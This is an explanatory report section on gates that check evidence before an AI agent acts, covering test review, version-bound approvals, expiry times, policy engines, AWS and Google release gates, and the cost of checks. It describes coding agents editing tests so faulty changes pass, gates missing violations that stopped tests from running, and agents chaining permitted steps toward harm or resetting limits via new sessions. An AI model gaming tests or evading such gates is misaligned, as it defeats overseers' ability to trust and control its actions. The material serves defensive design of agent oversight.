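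Tests are a particular weakness because a coding agent can change them along with the program. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, built a gate to catch these and other changes. It let through none of the 87 faulty changes in Zabolotnii's own collection, but only after Zabolotnii fixed seven gaps that the same collection had exposed.

A model from another company then wrote 124 new examples without seeing the gate. Of these, 79 contained a violation, and the gate let 35 through. Some of those were harmless or outside its scope, but the gate missed 16 of the 62 violations that it should have caught or did catch. Eight of those 16 stopped tests from running, after which an honest test service could still sign a statement that the tests had passed. A person should therefore review every change to the tests if the agent can edit them.

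The approval condition counts approvals but does not check who gave them. Code hosting services can require approval from someone other than the person who made the last change, and cancel approvals when the code changes again. The review system should apply both rules before it signs.

The sample statement from the test service also doesn't name a version of the software, and none of the six conditions compares versions. Unless the declared intent specifies an exact version and every authority checks that one, the tests, approvals and scan could each concern a different version. A statement that named both the version and the request would prevent mismatched evidence as well as reuse. Part of the hub's design is already in commercial use in Google Cloud's release gate, Binary Authorization, which also ties evidence to the version. After a test or scan, a person or an automated service signs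 a hash of that exact version, and the gate releases the program only if it has all the required signatures. Google Cloud's *Configure a multi-project setup* explains how to keep duties separate by putting releases, signers and signed statements under different projects.

An expiry time limits how long a change in a fact can go unnoticed between the check and the action, but it runs from when the statement was signed, which may be later than the work it describes. A scanner could sign a statement today that last week's scan found no flaws, even though researchers have published new ones since. The statement should therefore include the time of the scan. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a short expiry time or another check just before the action.

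An action can be backed by true statements, satisfy a sound rule and still serve a bad purpose. The hub doesn't verify that the declared intent is what the user wanted, and an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) proposes judging each action against everything the agent has done in the session. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but an email to an outside address straight after reading the records should raise suspicion. This requires judging an action's purpose, which is harder to reduce to a fixed rule than counting approvals.

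### Evidence that is unknown, outdated or contradictory

Zabolotnii built the coding gate to illustrate a broader proposal, the Runtime Assurance Contract. The agent may act only if every mandatory check returns pass, rather than fail or unknown. An approval applies to particular versions of the rule, input, output and other evidence, and lapses if any of them changes before the action. If the action needs a human reviewer and none is available in time, it waits or stops.

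The hub's statements expire after a set time, whereas the contract rejects an approval once the program has changed. If someone edits the program one minute into a five-minute approval, the hub could still accept the approval, at least when the statement doesn't name the version. In 18 scripted scenarios, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a variant that kept old approvals after a change was right in 13. The same author wrote the scenarios and the expected results, so this shows only that the program follows the policy.

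Zabolotnii also compared the contract with a gate that adds up risk scores. In a published example, three warning signs have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the gate blocks a change when the total reaches 0.6. No single warning reaches that threshold, so a change that hides a password in the code scores 0.30 and goes through. This gate let through 56 of 63 changes that it should have blocked, while the contract let through none. But if the threshold is lowered to 0.25 or less, any single warning is enough to block a change, and the gate and the contract agree on every case. They also missed the same violations in the examples written by the other model, because neither can block a violation that no detector flags.

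In a final test, an ordinary program that applied the same policy matched the contract on all 72 attempted actions. The contract is useful as a precise list of what a gate should track, but there is no evidence yet that it works better than other software with the same rules.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, add a category for conflicting evidence, which blocks the action just as missing or expired evidence does. In the hub, by contrast, two scanners' conflicting reports are stored under different names, and the disagreement has no effect unless the rule compares them. Wu and colleagues also make each permit valid for one use. In each of 100 trials, 32 programs tried to use the same permit at once, and exactly one succeeded. They state that their design does not establish "evidence truth".

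### Where existing policy engines get their facts

*External Data*, a guide for the widely used open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, describes five ways to supply a rule with outside data. It warns that the engine keeps only a copy of this data and is "not designed to be the source of truth".

| How the fact arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| In a signed token from the user's login | Stays the same until the user logs in again |
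| From the program that requests the decision | Only as reliable as that program |
| In a bulk download at intervals | Out of date between downloads |
| From a program that sends each change | Somewhat delayed |
| From a live query during the decision | No decision if the source is slow or down |

Delays can add up, so if a server copies the source every five minutes and the engine downloads from that server every two, a fact can be seven minutes old. The hub is most like the signed token, except that each statement covers one action instead of a whole login. The second method is risky for agents if the requesting program is the agent's own software, because the agent may then be able to write the facts.

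Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gate for agents that keeps its own history. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, the gate's rules can use the caller's identity, the details of the call, the time, signals from content filters and earlier events in the same session. *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if the gate has recorded an approval for the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. In an example from *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. This rule stops the agent from sending money to an account number it invented, but if the database behind the lookup contains a false one, the gate allows the transfer.

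The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns that anyone can reset a limit on the number of transfers by starting a new session. Rules that require an earlier approval don't have this weakness, because a new session has an empty history and the gate refuses the action. Companies that want to run the same rule language themselves need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable records (InfoQ, 2026), because the rules are only useful if the facts they check are reliable.

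### When the evidence is worth its cost

Collecting several signed statements takes time, and someone has to build and maintain each authority. Let *c* be the cost of the evidence for one action, *q* the chance that it prevents a harmful action, and *h* the harm avoided. The evidence is worth collecting if

*q* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose the evidence costs $2 per action. If it prevents one $500 mistake per 10,000 server restarts, it saves five cents per restart, which is less than it costs. If it prevents one $200,000 mistake per 1,000 releases, it saves $200 per release. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore reserves the hub for high-stakes actions and leaves each organisation to decide which those are.

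He and Yu propose several levels of checks instead of one. A simple restart needs only a check against fixed rules, while a change to a firewall needs votes from several automated reviewers and signatures from people. Agents may never delete audit logs. The prototype ran on one workstation with simulated actions, so it gives little idea of how long the checks would delay actions in a real company.

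Refusals have drawbacks too. If each of the three software authorities is unavailable 1% of the time, independently, the hub can't approve any release about 3% of the time. The sample rule could also block an urgent repair. If the software in use has two serious vulnerabilities and a new version fixes one of them, the scanner still reports the other, and the hub refuses a release that would make customers safer.

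Google's release gate has an emergency override, and its use is logged. He and Yu argue against bypassing the gate even in an emergency, because a bypass removes the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. They would instead issue narrow, short-lived permits through the gate and review them afterwards. For urgent repairs, a company could write a separate rule that still requires the tests and both approvals, but allows a known vulnerability if the version in use already has it.
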